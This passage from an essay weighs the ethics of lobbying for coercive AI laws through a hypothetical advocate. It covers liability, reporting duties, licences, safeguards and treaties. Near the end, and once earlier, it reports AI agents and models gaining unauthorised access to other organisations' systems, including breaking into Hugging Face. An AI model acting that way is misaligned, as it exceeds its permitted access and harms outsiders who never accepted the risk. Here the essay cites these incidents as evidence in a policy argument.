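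In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), Scott Alexander looks for a rule that doesn't require such calculations. He asks why it is wrong to assassinate an elected leader, even a terrible one. There is always some gun-owner who thinks the current leader is a disaster, so without a firm rule every leader would face constant attempts. You may be sure that killing the leader would turn out well, but many more people are sure of that than are right.

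Alexander first tries the rule that you should act as if everyone would do the same. Under that rule, Ukraine should abolish its army, because the world would be better if every country did. He then tries "don't be the first to break a working norm", but this would let him exaggerate a charity's benefits on his blog, since plenty of people already mislead their readers online. He ends up combining the two into a rule that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' lies don't doom him.

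He applies this to mass activism and to supporting AI companies, but not directly to lobbying for laws. Lobbying seems to pass, because Ruth has to convince a majority of legislators, while an assassin has to convince only himself. Even if everyone lobbied, most proposals would still fail. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

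A libertarian could reply that we already live in a world where everyone asks for force against their neighbours, and that such a world is bad. But then Alexander's exception would apply, because AI companies lobby too, and they would face less opposition if Ruth refused to lobby on principle.

The clause on military strikes in MIRI's draft treaty does worse on this test. It lets any one member act on its own judgement, so the decision could fall to whichever government is most alarmed, or most eager to damage a rival. This is much the same problem as with the gun-owners. Ruth could reduce it by asking that several independent governments agree before anyone attacks.

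Alexander's exception is easy to abuse. He thinks losing 10% of his votes or donations to less honest rivals wouldn't justify misleading people, but he can't say what percentage would. He also notices that his rule seems to permit taking a job as a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard. Ruth should therefore be suspicious if she finds herself arguing that the industry's tactics force her to copy them.

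### Does it matter what Ruth believes?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, argues that whether someone breaks a deontological rule depends on what she thinks she is doing. A guest breaks a rule of your house if she smashes your glass on purpose, but not if she drops it by accident. Likewise, someone who works for an AI company breaks a constraint only if he believes the company is likely to do great harm. The reply adds that critics whose real objection is that his beliefs are false should tell him so rather than accuse him of crossing a moral line.

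This helps Ruth only partly. She intends officials to threaten developers, so she can't say the coercion was an accident. But she believes the officials would be stopping people who endanger others. On this view, she hasn't broken a rule against coercing harmless people, even if Northgate's model turns out to be safe. A lobbyist who thought the model was harmless and wanted only to ruin a competitor would have broken it.

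One commenter objected that a rule should hold even when you believe it gives the wrong answer, so that people who disagree can rely on one another. A second commenter thought that "thou shalt not kill" loses its force once you add exceptions for people with good reasons. The post's author answered that people already read the commandment as a rule against murder, which by definition involves intent.

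The first objection is a good one, because sincere belief would otherwise clear the man with the Molotov cocktail. Ruth's beliefs can affect whether her request for the licence law is meant to protect people or bully them, but they shouldn't affect whether she may use private violence or fake a test result. The rules against those acts are meant to restrain people who feel certain.

### Asking for less contested force

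Ruth can also lower the risk of doing wrong by changing what she asks for. Barrett and Schmidt imagine two reasonable people who both think having no law would be disastrous. Each favours a law that the other thinks would be disastrous, but both find a third law acceptable. Someone who gives each person's view a 50% chance of being right should probably choose the third law, even though it is certain not to be the best. Barrett and Schmidt also think a law becomes harder to justify as more reasonable people object to it and as their objections get stronger.

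Liability is the least contested measure. If Northgate's model destroys a hospital's records, a court makes Northgate pay, and even most anarchists think people should pay for the damage they do. But a company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for some of the risk in advance. It is a little more contested because it also coerces companies that have harmed nobody. Insurers might also refuse to cover the worst cases.

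A reporting duty forces companies to give information, but Ruth has a special reason to favor it, because the reports could show whether stronger measures are needed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. They want the first rules to help people find and study the risks.

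If Ruth lobbies for licences, she also has to be right that the state may stop people before they hurt anyone and that an agency can tell which training runs are dangerous. A fixed limit on computation is more contested, because it stops even runs that a developer could prove safe, and strikes on countries outside a treaty are the most contested.

### Safeguards and their costs

A narrow law coerces fewer harmless people, but it is easier to evade and can miss incidents it was meant to catch. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to report "serious incidents", a term that covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying models. When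 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026, the only category that plausibly fit was harm to property or the environment. A broader definition would catch more near misses, but it would also make companies report many trivial ones.

Notice makes force easier to avoid, which is most of what Yudkowsky likes about lawful force. But it also gives a defiant company time to keep training, and fourteen days' notice is about 15% of a three-month run. An appeal does the same if the run continues until the judge decides. If the run has to stop first, a hearing within ten days would limit the loss from a mistaken order to ten days of computing.

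Compensation of the kind Nozick proposed would partly answer Fairlight's complaint about its weather model. If the agency refused twelve safe runs a year and each delay cost $5 million, compensation would come to $60 million a year, which is cheap for a national safety programme. But an agency that paid out of its own budget might start approving doubtful runs, so the money should come from elsewhere, such as a levy on licences.

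Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Finke points out that a fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expect a limit to end can spend the last months preparing to scale up, and lobbyists can organise around the date. He recommends a fixed period for a treaty, after which a body set up at the start decides what would make further development safe. He would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because that is about as long as the fastest large AI data centre took to build. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, which gives the other members more time to react but keeps an unwilling country bound for longer.

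Temporary rules can also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the worry that governments would keep extending a pause they had meant to be short, and compares this to Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Ruth could ask for a law that lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. But a deadlocked legislature might then let it lapse while the danger was growing.

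### The risk of asking for too little

Every safeguard makes it less likely that the state will wrong Dana, but most make it slightly more likely that a dangerous run will finish. Barrett and Schmidt think moral uncertainty gives us some reason to lean against coercion, because many plausible theories say that coercion needs a special justification and none says that failing to coerce is wrong in itself. But they don't think this reason is enough when failing to pass a law might be disastrous, and they mention harm to future generations as a case where a government may have to override reasonable objections.

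Not lobbying could also be a serious wrong. Ruth knows of a danger that she thinks could kill her neighbours, and she has the time and skill to warn legislators about it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that lobbying is gravely wrong, she should also ask how likely it is that keeping quiet is gravely wrong. If that chance is also 10%, and the two wrongs would be equally bad, they cancel out and leave her with her ordinary reasons for lobbying.

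But Ruth can't let the size of the disaster decide everything, just as the police couldn't in the case of the student's homework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a problem for both consequentialists and their critics. If she dismisses a 3% moral doubt as too remote to consider, she can't also demand a ban because of a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

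The evidence of danger is stronger than that. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies in May. Although these incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone, they show that developers sometimes lose control of what their models do to outsiders, who hadn't agreed to take that risk.

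The mildest measures may also be the wrong kind. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky would let customers and the company decide about a product that endangers only willing customers, and let each region decide about one that harms bystanders, such as cigarettes. He thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the world calls for a treaty. If he is right about superintelligence, asking only for liability is easiest on an advocate's conscience but least likely to protect anyone.

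Suppose Ruth campaigns only for a reporting duty. Two years later, a report shows that Northgate is about to start a run that its own engineers think is dangerous, and no official has the power to stop it. Her neighbours could fairly complain that she had been more careful about Dana's rights than about their lives. She could also have asked for a clause letting a judge halt a run for thirty days on evidence from the company's own reports.
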